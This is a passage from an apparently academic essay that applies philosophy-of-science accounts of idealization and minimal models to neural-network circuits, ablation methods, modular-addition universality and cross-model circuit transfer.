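This idealization holds everything outside the circuit at a fixed value on every input, which is false of the intact network. Interchange ablation relies on a different false assumption, that the parts outside the circuit take the values they would have on the partner prompt.

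The standard comparison is with the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ to the amount of gas $n$, with $R$ a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules are points that take up no space and exert no force on one another. No real molecules are like this. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out a derivation that shows where the assumption comes in. If $N$ particles don't interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are, so the range of possible arrangements grows as $V^N$. The pressure then follows:

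$$Z = V^N f(T)^N, \qquad P = kT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

Here $Z$ is a weighted count of the states the gas could be in, $f(T)$ is a factor that depends only on temperature, and $k$ is a constant of nature. If the particles repelled one another, the position of one would restrict the others, and the factor $V^N$ would be wrong. The error is tiny in a thin, hot gas, but at high pressure it is large enough that physicists switch to the van der Waals equation, which adds terms for the interactions.

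Both assumptions remove a real influence. The point-particle assumption removes the forces between molecules, and mean ablation removes the information about the particular input that parts outside the circuit would have passed on. The physicist treats every molecule alike, so needs only one argument for why the forces don't matter. But a mask freezes only some parts of the network, so in principle each frozen part needs its own justification.

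In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik distinguishes an idealization, which is a false assumption, from the idealized representation it makes possible. The ideal gas law, for example, is a representation that is approximately true of many gases, even though the assumption that gases are made of point particles is true of none. An unrealistic ablated network is therefore not, by itself, an objection to a circuit, because the circuit's account of how the network picks a name could still be roughly right.

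### Three kinds of idealization

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg sorted idealizations by what scientists want to achieve with them. Galilean idealization distorts a system to make a problem easier to solve. Ernan McMullin had described this kind in 1985. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he thought it acceptable as long as scientists could in principle replace the distortions as their science progressed. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most to a phenomenon, and its users don't plan to put the others back. Multiple-models idealization uses several models at once, each capturing something the others miss. For example, chemists use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, even though their assumptions are incompatible.

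Pruning is closest to minimalist idealization. It makes little sense as Galilean idealization, because the full network is already easy to run. A mean-ablation experiment often saves no computation, since the experimenter runs the whole network and overwrites some of its activations. The distortion is meant to leave a person with fewer parts to think about, and the search objective promotes this through the penalty $\lambda$ on every part kept.

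A collection of circuits looks more like multiple-models idealization. A part that belongs to only one of two circuits is active in one model and frozen in the other, so the two models can't both be literally true of the network. That is acceptable if each circuit is an idealized model of one behavior, but it is a serious problem for Kästner and Crook, who want an account of the whole system and would have to join contradictory models.

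### Distorting only what makes no difference

Michael Strevens's *Depth* (2011) gives the most widely used account of when an idealization is harmless. Strevens holds that a good causal explanation is the least detailed causal account that still implies the phenomenon or makes it highly probable. Many causes affect how a phenomenon occurs without affecting whether it occurs. Collisions in a gas change the path of every molecule, but the pressure still doubles when the volume halves. An idealization is harmless if it distorts only such causes. Strevens thinks it is also useful, because denying an obvious fact emphasizes to the reader that the fact doesn't matter to the explanation.

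*The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, by Strevens, says the simplest way to make an idealization is to start with a completely accurate model and set some parameter to a value it doesn't have, often zero. A physicist studying a cannonball might set air resistance to zero. Strevens says the accurate model comes first only "notionally", because scientists almost never have one. Interpretability researchers do have one, since they can run the trained network. When they ablate part of it, they carry out his procedure literally, and they can measure whether the ablation did any harm.

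To turn his account into a condition on ablated parts, let $b(x)$ be the network's answer on input $x$, and let $b_Y(x)$ be its answer when the researcher ablates a set of parts $Y$. The circuit $C$ is a harmless idealization over a task distribution $D$ if

$$b_Y(x) = b(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } D \text{ and every set } Y \text{ of parts outside } C$$

This adapts the "elimination" rule that *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) drew from Strevens's work and applied to other explanation methods. The adapted rule requires much more than a sufficiency score, which covers only the case where $Y$ is everything outside the circuit, and which averages over inputs.

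A circuit violates the condition if some part outside it determines the answer on certain sentences. It can also violate the condition when the ablated network gets every answer right. Suppose that on one sentence the circuit contributes 1 to the logit difference, while outside head A adds 2 more than its average and outside head B adds 2 less than its average. The full network gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the right name has the higher logit. Ablating A and B together also gives 1, and the circuit looks sufficient. But ablating A alone gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the wrong name has the higher logit. The standard test doesn't detect this because it ablates both heads together, and their effects cancel. Testing every set of heads is infeasible because the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit form about $3 \times 10^{35}$ sets, but researchers could test each head alone and then a random sample of larger sets.

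Whether a circuit is only an idealized model also depends on what it is supposed to explain. On average, Wang and colleagues' circuit falls 0.46 short of the full network's logit difference of 3.56. This shortfall may not matter if the circuit is meant to explain why the network usually favors the right name over the wrong one. But if it is meant to explain the size of the logit difference, the ablated heads account for about an eighth of it, so freezing them distorts something relevant.

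The condition is too lenient in one respect. In Wang and colleagues' example of a network with two identical circuits, freezing the second changes no answers, so the first counts as a harmless idealization and the second as irrelevant. The same reasoning would equally mark the first as irrelevant. Passing the test shows that the answer doesn't depend on the outside parts while the circuit is working, but those parts may be doing the same job as the circuit.

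In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice raises a more general difficulty for Strevens's account, which requires separating what a model gets right from what it distorts. Rice argues that the assumptions in an idealized model often interact, so that the model misrepresents most features of its target at once. A circuit can have a similar problem. Its mask lists exactly which parts are kept and which are frozen, but every kept part receives a sum that includes the frozen values, so its activations may differ from those in the intact network. The mask therefore shows which weights are the network's own, but the activations have to be measured to find out how much they are distorted.

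### Whether the falsehood itself helps

Philosophers who agree that idealized models are useful disagree about why. The dispute is about "veritism", which Nawar (2021) divides into two claims: that some state involving truth, such as true belief or knowledge, is the fundamental value in inquiry, and that truth is the aim of belief. Potochnik and Catherine Elgin think idealizations are a reason to give up veritism, because the falsity of their assumptions itself contributes to understanding.

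Potochnik argues that an explanation must be accurate enough, but must also produce understanding in the people who want it. People understand a complicated system by grasping a simple pattern in it, and a false assumption can remove complications that would hide the pattern. For example, biologists who use game theory to explain why animals cooperate assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, although real inheritance is much more complicated. A model with realistic genetics would be more accurate for any one species, but it would no longer show a pattern that also covers bacteria and governments. Potochnik adds that the false assumption is informative, because it indicates that the complications of real inheritance don't disrupt the pattern.

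She also points out that scientists still use the ideal gas law to explain things although they have the more accurate van der Waals equation, and that they give several different accounts of the same phenomenon. If they valued only truth, they would replace the less accurate accounts and merge the rest.

Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". In *True Enough* (2017), she argues that they work by exemplifying features they share with the real system, as a paint chip shows a wall's color but not its size. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), she goes further, arguing that scientists ought to neglect the features a model omits, because too much information hides the patterns, and that many real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions.

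Other philosophers think that falsehoods only help people reach truths. According to Potochnik, Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists of true propositions, which don't include idealizations, while Kareem Khalifa requires belief in an approximately true explanation and treats idealizations as scaffolding for the human mind. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, calls her version the extraction view. She holds that working with a falsehood can enable someone to understand a thing, but that only the truths they extract from it are part of what they understand.

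Sullivan and Khalifa support this side by deriving the ideal gas law without the false assumption. Physicists can write the behavior of a real gas as a series:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \cdots$$

The term with $B$ comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ from triplets, and so on. For a thin gas $V$ is large, so every term after the first nearly vanishes, leaving the ideal gas law. Anyone who works through this learns that the interactions are irrelevant without having to pretend that they don't exist. If those terms had not been negligible, the point-particle assumption would have misled people. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the assumption is informative only where it agrees with the accurate account, and that its falsehood only saves effort.

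Sullivan and Khalifa argue that making a truth easier to notice isn't valuable in itself, since bias and illusion also make things noticeable. They also imagine people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by supposing that gas particles are a community of sentient beings who have banished him. The supposition leads these people to a truth, but that hardly makes it good reasoning.

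The two sides would judge a circuit by somewhat different standards. For Pincock, Lawler and Khalifa, a circuit succeeds if a researcher can extract from it statements that are true, or nearly true, of the intact network, such as "on these sentences, the name mover heads copy the name that occurs once". The frozen averages helped establish this statement but are not part of it. Sullivan and Khalifa's argument suggests also checking whether the researcher can reach the same conclusion with the parts outside the circuit running normally.

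On Potochnik's view, a circuit succeeds if it shows a pattern that the full network at least roughly follows and that answers the researcher's question. A researcher who has such a circuit doesn't need to replace it with a larger, more accurate one. Two researchers with different questions could have different circuits for the same behavior, and both could be right.

In most cases the same circuits would meet both standards. The results differ when a pattern is visible only while the parts outside the circuit are frozen. On Elgin's view, such a pattern could be a real regularity that the network's other activity usually hides. Sullivan and Khalifa would want evidence for it that doesn't depend on the ablation. Their demand seems reasonable for neural networks, because an ablation can create a pattern as well as reveal one, for instance by freezing a part that normally cancels another part's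 signal. Elgin also requires theories to be "tethered" to the phenomena they concern, so a researcher who shares her view needs evidence from the intact network too.

### Explanation methods as idealized models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, used the philosophy of idealization to defend methods that explain one AI system by building a second, simpler one. His main example is LIME, which explains one decision at a time. It makes small changes to the input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear equation to the results. The equation's largest terms show which features mattered most, such as an applicant's debt in a decision to refuse a loan.

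Critics object that this is rationalization. The linear equation works nothing like the network and sometimes gives different answers, so it seems to leave people with only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because the ideal gas law has the same two faults and still helps people understand gases.

Fleisher proposes three signs that distinguish an idealization from a mistake. A good idealization makes the model simple enough to understand. It "flags" irrelevant factors by giving them a value so obviously false that a competent reader sees they don't matter. It also focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. Fleisher treats these signs as evidence that can be outweighed, and he counts them only for a model that already predicts well, since anyone can invent a model that is simple and wrong.

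A pruned subnetwork is a better candidate for explaining a network than LIME is, because it computes with the network's own weights. It is also simpler than the full network, though a circuit with thousands of edges may still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

Flagging the ablated value as fictional is harder. Zero ablation does this well because zero is often an obviously unnatural value, but that unnatural value can also disrupt every later part of the network that relies on the usual one. Mean ablation is less disruptive, but an average activation looks much like an ordinary one, so a reader could easily forget that it is fictional.

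The third sign allows more idealization than Strevens does. Fleisher takes an example from Potochnik's earlier work, a model of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to other bats that failed to find food. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Chance and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, and the model leaves them out because their effects would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing. By this standard, researchers may freeze parts of a network that affect its output, as long as those parts belong to a different pattern from the one being studied. Wang and colleagues chose averages that preserved a sentence's grammar. Any head that makes GPT-2 small predict a name at all has a large effect on its output, but researchers can legitimately freeze that head if they are asking why the model predicts "Mary" and not "John".

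Fleisher also considers how anyone could know that an idealized model of a poorly understood system isn't just a story. He answers that this problem arises throughout science, including in the study of climate and subatomic particles, and that scientists judge models by their predictions and explanatory power. He admits that LIME and competing methods often give conflicting explanations of the same decision, and that people can build systems for which these methods give misleading explanations. He concludes only that such methods aren't misguided in principle, which leaves open whether any particular LIME explanation or circuit is a good one.

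### Separating idealizations from deceptive explanations

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealization, but not that they achieve it. Her example of a failed idealization is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its makers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometers, but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. As a result, the model overstated how much of the pollution came from farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The 5-kilometer limit was no more false than the point-particle assumption, but it distorted something that mattered to the question the model was used to answer.

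Her framework evaluates a method in four stages. The first is its purpose, which might be to understand a decision, find a bug or advise the person affected. The second is the idealization practice, such as minimalist idealization, and a reason to think it suits the purpose. The third is the practice's ideals and the rules that turn them into tests. The last is the explanation users receive, which shouldn't mislead them about what the method has distorted. An idealization can fail at any stage, or because two stages don't fit together.

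For minimalist idealization, she considers three rules. "Map" requires the simple model to give the same output as the original on every input. "Elimination" requires the original's decision to stay the same when one removes any features the explanation treats as irrelevant. Under "Prob", either rule need only hold with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan then applied the framework to LIME and to SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a decision among the input's features. Both fail the map condition. In earlier tests, the best method of this type agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan doubts that even an 80% threshold would show that a method has found the causes of a decision. She knew of no direct test of the elimination condition, but other researchers had produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid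 the most important feature, which suggests that the methods don't reliably satisfy elimination.

Counterfactual explanations have a different problem. They identify a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as a lower debt for a rejected loan applicant. Their defenders say they can't be false, because they come from the original model. Sullivan replies that the method still has to select one change out of many, and that the selection can mislead. If the applicant wants to know what to do next, the explanation has to name something they can change, so if the model rejected them mainly because of their race, useful advice has to leave out the main reason. Such advice is acceptable, but it becomes deceptive if the applicant receives it as the reason for the decision. Good advice also depends on facts about the world that most of these methods don't try to model,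 such as how a change in income would affect the applicant's debts.

A circuit can give the wrong idea of how a network works even when all its weights come from that network, because the choice of which weights to keep can be misleading. Sullivan's reply therefore also applies to defenders of circuits, who might be tempted by the same argument, that a circuit can't be false of a network because it consists of the network's own weights.

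She suggests that some of these methods might work better as a set of models than individually. For instance, attacks designed for LIME didn't work against SHAP. But combining models that conflict would require a rule, and seeing several explanations at once can confuse people.

### Applying the criteria to a mean-ablated circuit

Sullivan's cases don't include circuits. Her questions apply to them fairly easily, but the answers for a mean-ablated circuit, such as the one for IOI, come from applying her framework and are not her own claims.

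The IOI circuit is useful for understanding how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in 15 kinds of sentence, but much less useful for predicting what the model will do with other text. The frozen averages come from sentences built on the same templates, so heads that are irrelevant there may matter elsewhere. Someone who cites the circuit as an account of how the model keeps track of people is using the same idealization for a different purpose, much as a shortcut that made the Dutch model easier to compute was used to decide who was to blame.

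The practice is minimalist idealization, and whether it is justified depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues had a good reason for choosing theirs, since it removes only the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect. A researcher who averages over whatever text is available would also need to justify that choice.

Sufficiency scores test neither of Sullivan's two main rules. Map concerns individual inputs, but an average score doesn't show how often the circuit and the network agree. Researchers could count the agreements, and a circuit that agreed with the network on 99% of inputs would satisfy a strict version of prob. Elimination is easier to test on circuits than on LIME, because ablation already removes parts. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is similar, but it removes parts of the circuit, whereas elimination removes only parts outside it, so a circuit could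 pass either test and fail the other.

Circuits may do worst at the last stage. Physicists who use the ideal gas law know that molecules interact, even though the law assumes they don't. A typical circuit diagram shows the kept parts and their connections but omits the false assumptions. Readers can't tell from it whether the missing heads were set to zero or to an average, which sentences the average came from, or how often the circuit disagrees with the network. A few lines beside the diagram would be enough to state this.

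### Whether anyone knows what the search has distorted

A circuit found by automated search may not qualify as an idealization. A physicist who idealizes knows which assumption is false, roughly why it does no harm, and when to stop relying on it. An automated search returns only a list of ones and zeros, without reasons. Strevens reserves the word "idealization" for deliberate fictions, and *Idealization and abstraction* likewise defines it as a deliberate mismatch between model and world, distinct from error. If nobody knew that a deleted head mattered, its deletion looks more like an error.

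The search objective shows how little a zero means. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each part kept, the search does best to drop a part whenever

$$L_{\text{task}}(\text{without the part}) - L_{\text{task}}(\text{with the part}) < \lambda$$

A zero therefore means that, given everything else in the mask, keeping the part would lower the loss by less than the penalty for keeping it. The part might do nothing, a little, or a lot that some kept part can also do. Small effects can also accumulate. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and each of 100 parts lowers the loss by 0.005, the search should drop all of them, and if their effects add up, the loss rises by 0.5. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every circuit to reach the same target loss, but that limits only the total increase in loss and doesn't show which deletions caused it.

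The best reply is that the researcher does the idealizing, not the search. A researcher who chooses mean ablation knows which assumption is false because they imposed it. They don't yet know whether it is harmless, but scientists in other fields often have to find that out afterwards too. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) discuss whether scientists must de-idealize a model, that is, make it more realistic, before they are justified in using it. They think philosophers have made this requirement too strict, and they describe several looser procedures from physics that can still show how a model supports conclusions about the world.

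De-idealizing a circuit is unusually easy because the accurate model, the full network, is available. A researcher can restore the real activations of the parts outside the circuit, a few at a time, and check whether the answers change and whether the kept parts still perform the same functions. This is roughly like adding terms to the series for a real gas. A mask published with only a sufficiency score doesn't meet the objection. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues simplified by hand meets it well, because they could say what was false in the circuit and had tested whether it mattered.

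A physicist can work out how wrong the ideal gas law will be at an untested pressure, because the terms in the series for a real gas shrink in a known way as the gas gets thinner. No comparable theory relates the error of a mean-ablated circuit to an input's distance from the reference set. A researcher can measure the error on any sentence they test, but has no formula for predicting it on other sentences.

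## The view that a circuit is a minimal model of many networks

Mechanists and defenders of idealization both compare a circuit with the network it came from. But different networks often learn the same task, and a researcher may want to know why they all do it in similar ways. Physicists answer such questions with minimal models, which are very simple systems that needn't resemble any real system in detail.

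Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that minimal models explain because a separate argument shows that the details in which real systems differ don't affect the behavior being explained, not because the models share features with those systems. Weisberg's minimalist idealization and Strevens's account both require more of the model itself, which must get the important causes in its target right.

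### How a caricature explains a fluid

Batterman and Rice's main example, which McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, summarizes, concerns fluids. Water and oil have different molecules, yet the same equations describe how both flow, and those equations don't mention molecules. A computer model called a lattice gas automaton also reproduces the flow. In this model, particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid according to fixed rules. Averaging over many grid points gives a momentum for each region, and in a channel the averages follow the same curve as smooth flow through a real pipe:

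$$\text{momentum} \;\propto\; 1 - \frac{y^2}{R^2}$$

Here $y$ is the distance from the center and $R$ is the distance from the center to the wall, so the fluid moves fastest at the center and is still at the wall. No real fluid consists of particles on a hexagonal grid.

To explain why the caricature works, Batterman and Rice turn to renormalization, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly removes small-scale detail. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, illustrates it with a magnet, modeled as a grid of 81 "spins" that each point up or down. The physicist divides the grid into nine blocks of nine, replaces each block with one spin pointing the way most of the block's spins did, rescales the grid and repeats the process. After many rounds on a large enough grid, systems that began with different details can arrive at the same fixed point, a description that further rounds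 leave unchanged. Such systems behave alike on large scales, and physicists say they belong to the same universality class.

For fluids, the features that matter are locality, conservation and symmetry. Roughly, particles affect only their neighbors, collisions don't create or destroy matter or momentum, and no direction is special. The lattice gas has all three features, so its other peculiarities don't affect the curve.

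It isn't obvious in advance which details will matter. Near a fluid's critical temperature, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the distance from that temperature. The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. A three-dimensional magnet, whose magnetization shrinks in the same way, has an exponent of 0.315, which Batterman counts as the same within experimental error. The exponent for a two-dimensional magnetic film is 0.125, so the number of dimensions matters even though the kind of molecule doesn't.

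### Whether shared membership explains anything

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Lange (2015) objects that this account can't show why the model explains the fluid and not the other way round. If the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one class, water should equally explain the lattice gas, yet scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a messy real system. Lange also thinks that Batterman and Rice rely on common features after all, since the model and the fluid share membership in a class. He denies, too, that an explanation must account for the shared features themselves, since a symmetry can explain a flow even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds.

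McKenna replies that the argument that puts the lattice gas and the water in one class provides the explanation, rather than the lattice gas or the water itself. It explains the pattern that many different fluids flow alike. Batterman accepts that the model and the fluid share important features, but asks how anyone knows that those features are the important ones. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who thought that a computer big enough to solve the exact equations for a substance could give the right exponent and still leave people with no idea why the exponent depends on so little.

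McKenna's reply works, but he concedes a lot, since on his reading a minimal model by itself explains nothing about any particular system. Lange's point about common features also partly holds, because the argument from renormalization does end with a list of features that every member of the class has. The remaining dispute is whether naming them would have been enough. For circuits it wouldn't be, because researchers don't know in advance which features of a network matter.

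### What this requires of circuits

A circuit is a minimal model only if something about it recurs in networks that differ in random starting weights, size or architecture, and there is a reason why those differences don't matter. The circuit doesn't have to match the parts of any one network, just as the lattice gas doesn't match the molecules of any fluid. Such a match wouldn't be enough either, because a perfect account of 26 heads in GPT-2 small might describe an accident of one training run.

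It is less clear what has to recur. Interpretability researchers have a "universality hypothesis", that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. But in *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, Rice argues that the systems in a universality class may have very different causes and mechanisms. If so, a circuit and a large network could belong to the same class but work differently inside, and studying the circuit would not reveal the large network's internal steps. Researchers who study circuits to learn about those steps need the steps themselves to recur, at least in outline.

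If researchers find the same circuit in many networks but can't explain why it recurs, they have only observed a regularity, which may fail in the next network. Physicists can use renormalization to explain why different systems behave alike, but interpretability researchers have no equally general method. They have come closest to one on a single arithmetic task.

### Networks that learn modular addition

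Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so $(9+5) \bmod 12 = 2$. Researchers train small networks to compute $(a+b) \bmod n$ because they can analyze these networks almost completely.

At first the evidence went against universality, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one-layer transformers place the numbers on several circles, each with its own frequency $f$:

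$$E_a = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\; \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right]$$

The networks then seemed to add the angles of $a$ and $b$, which gives the position of $a+b$ on the circle. This became known as the Clock. The same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that other training settings produced a different circuit, the Pizza, which adds the two points as vectors. By a standard identity,

$$E_a + E_b = 2\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\left[\cos\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n},\; \sin\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right]$$

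The part in brackets depends on $a+b$, as it should. The factor in front depends on $a-b$, so a Pizza's signal is weak for some pairs of numbers, whereas a Clock's is equally strong for all pairs. Zhong and colleagues found both circuits in one network.

The result has also been hard to extend to other tasks. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues had proposed a generalized version of Nanda's algorithm that would also cover permutations, or reorderings of a list. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that they had learned a different algorithm.

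McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the modular addition networks do share one algorithm when it is described more abstractly. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how two remainders can identify a number. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, several leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In the networks, each neuron of a given frequency also responds to a set of candidate answers, but these are neighbors on a circle rather than numbers with exactly the same remainder. The networks single out the answer by combining a few frequencies.

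They model the network's score for a candidate answer $k$ as

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell\,(k-a-b)}{n}$$

where $m$ is the number of frequencies. For the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the total is $m$. For a wrong answer the cosines tend to disagree, and the total is lower. McCracken and colleagues proved that if the frequencies are random, the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

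$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, five frequencies are enough for $n = 59$, and seven are enough for $n = 590$.

This theorem plays part of the role that renormalization plays for fluids by showing why the particular frequencies are irrelevant. Two networks with different frequencies can both succeed because almost any handful will do. McCracken and colleagues also tested the account on multilayer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers. They found that the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of $n$, as predicted, and that in most training settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with simple sine curves did not reduce the network's accuracy.

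Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the distinction between Clocks and Pizzas. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and plotted each group's inputs for every pair of numbers. The Clock network they tested was one that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published. In it, as in the Pizza network, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions and formed a filled disc, the shape that vector addition produces, whereas a true Clock would have produced a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

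The circular arrangement of numbers, at least, seems to be widespread. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies from 2022 to 2025 in which networks arranged numbers in a circle.

The agreement isn't complete. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, without first adding them, form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions, and the disc is a flattened version of it. One-layer perceptrons without a trainable embedding (a learned list of numbers for each input) use all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues can switch a network from one solution to the other by adding layers or an embedding, but they don't know why. An account of which details are irrelevant should cover a design choice with such a large effect. They also only conjecture that the algorithm extends to the many related tasks between modular addition and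 permutations.

Still, this is the best case so far for treating what networks learn as a universality class, and pruning has little role in it. A subnetwork pruned from one of these networks would consist of particular neurons with particular frequencies, and the theorem shows that these details are irrelevant. The subnetwork would be one more member of the class, and the explanation would come from the theorem.

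### Transferring circuits between language models

Nobody has a comparable theorem for language tasks, but researchers can check whether circuits recur. Shao, Cohen and colleagues review mixed evidence in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026). In one study they cite, similar algorithms appeared at different model sizes and stages of training, though the components varied. In another, models that handle more than text had structurally different circuits for the same tasks.

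Shao and colleagues tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. They scored the importance of each of 528 parts of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters, then learned a matrix $W$ that converts these scores into scores for the 700 parts of a 3-billion-parameter model:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{large}} = s_{\text{small}}\,W$$

The predicted scores, mapped to values between 0 and 1, serve as a mask for interchange ablation. Training adjusts $W$, not the mask itself, so that a small circuit gives output probabilities close to the full model's. In the hardest test, $W$ was trained on five tasks and applied to a sixth.

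Each result in the table summarizes the usual sufficiency score over circuits of many sizes. A random matrix gets 0.25 on every task. As a control, Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores before converting them.

| Task | Found directly in the large model | Transferred from the small model | Small model's scores scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
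| Multiple-choice questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

On four of the six tasks, the transferred circuit did at least as well as one found directly in the large model. Scrambling usually ruined the transferred circuit's performance, so the small model's circuit carries information about the large model's.

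How much the small model's circuit contributes is harder to judge. Training fits the matrix's 369,600 entries to the large model's own outputs, so $W$ can learn which of that model's parts matter for many tasks, regardless of what the small model does. That would explain why scrambled scores still gave 0.40 on easy science questions. Some held-out tasks also resembled training tasks, since $W$ had trained on subtraction before the test on addition, and vice versa. Indirect object identification does not closely resemble any of the other tasks, and there the transferred circuit beat the scrambled one by only 0.03. Transfer was weaker between models further apart in size, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family.

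Importance scores also don't show what a part does. A head in the small model and a head in the large one could both matter for subtraction but compute different things. The results are therefore evidence that related models divide computation among their parts in partly similar ways, but they don't establish that the models share a mechanism.

### Weight-sparse models as stand-ins

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers can use their weight-sparse transformers as "model organisms", the way biologists use fruit flies to learn about animals in general. They think it plausible that transformers learn universal circuit motifs, patterns that appear in sparse and dense models of every size. If so, researchers could find the motifs in sparse models, perhaps ones as capable as GPT-3, and then know what to look for in the most advanced models.

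Their evidence for this is preliminary. Sparse and dense models predict largely the same tokens well and badly, and both make mistakes on long nested lists. But models trained on the same kind of text might share these behaviors even if their internal mechanisms were quite different.

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with a set of "bridges" that connect its internal computations to those of an existing dense model. A bridge sits before each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activations at that point into sparse-model activations by multiplying them by a matrix and keeping only the largest results. Its decoder $g_i$, another matrix, converts sparse-model activations into dense-model activations.

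Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimizes three others. The simplest penalizes bad translations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NMSE}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\left(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\right) + \text{NMSE}\left(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\right)$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations at bridge $i$, and NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations.

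Two models could satisfy this condition by holding the same information and still use it differently, so the other losses come from hybrid forward passes. The researchers run the dense model up to bridge $i$, encode its activations, and let the sparse model finish the computation. They also do the reverse, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one. Writing $S_i$ and $D_i$ for the rest of the sparse and dense models from that point on, the losses are

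$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\left(y^{d},\, S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\left(y^{d},\, D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\right)$$

where $y^d$ is the dense model's own prediction and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but a model with eight such layers has $2^8 = 256$ mixtures. Gao and colleagues use only those that switch models once.

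Low hybrid losses would be better evidence of a shared computation than matching outputs, because each model has to be able to take over from the other partway through. But the sparse model matches the dense one because it was trained to. A minimal model requires networks to reach the same solution independently, and a bridge can't show that they do. A bridged sparse model is more like a custom-made replacement for one dense network, as Gao and colleagues also describe it.

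### Steering a dense model through a bridge

Gao and colleagues tried the bridges in two experiments on a four-layer dense model. In one, the model read code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. The bridged sparse model had a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, much like the one in the string-closing circuit. They measured how this channel's activation changed when the string opened with a single quotation mark instead. They then used the bridge to translate that difference into a change in the dense model's activations, which they applied at strengths from 0 to 1. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark increased steeply as the strength rose.

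The other experiment used the fact that in Python, a colon follows `while True` but a new line follows `return True`. One channel in the sparse model was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which end in a colon. The researchers gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and pushed its activations toward the values for `while True`. This made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker. They describe the result as consistent with having partly edited the model's representation.

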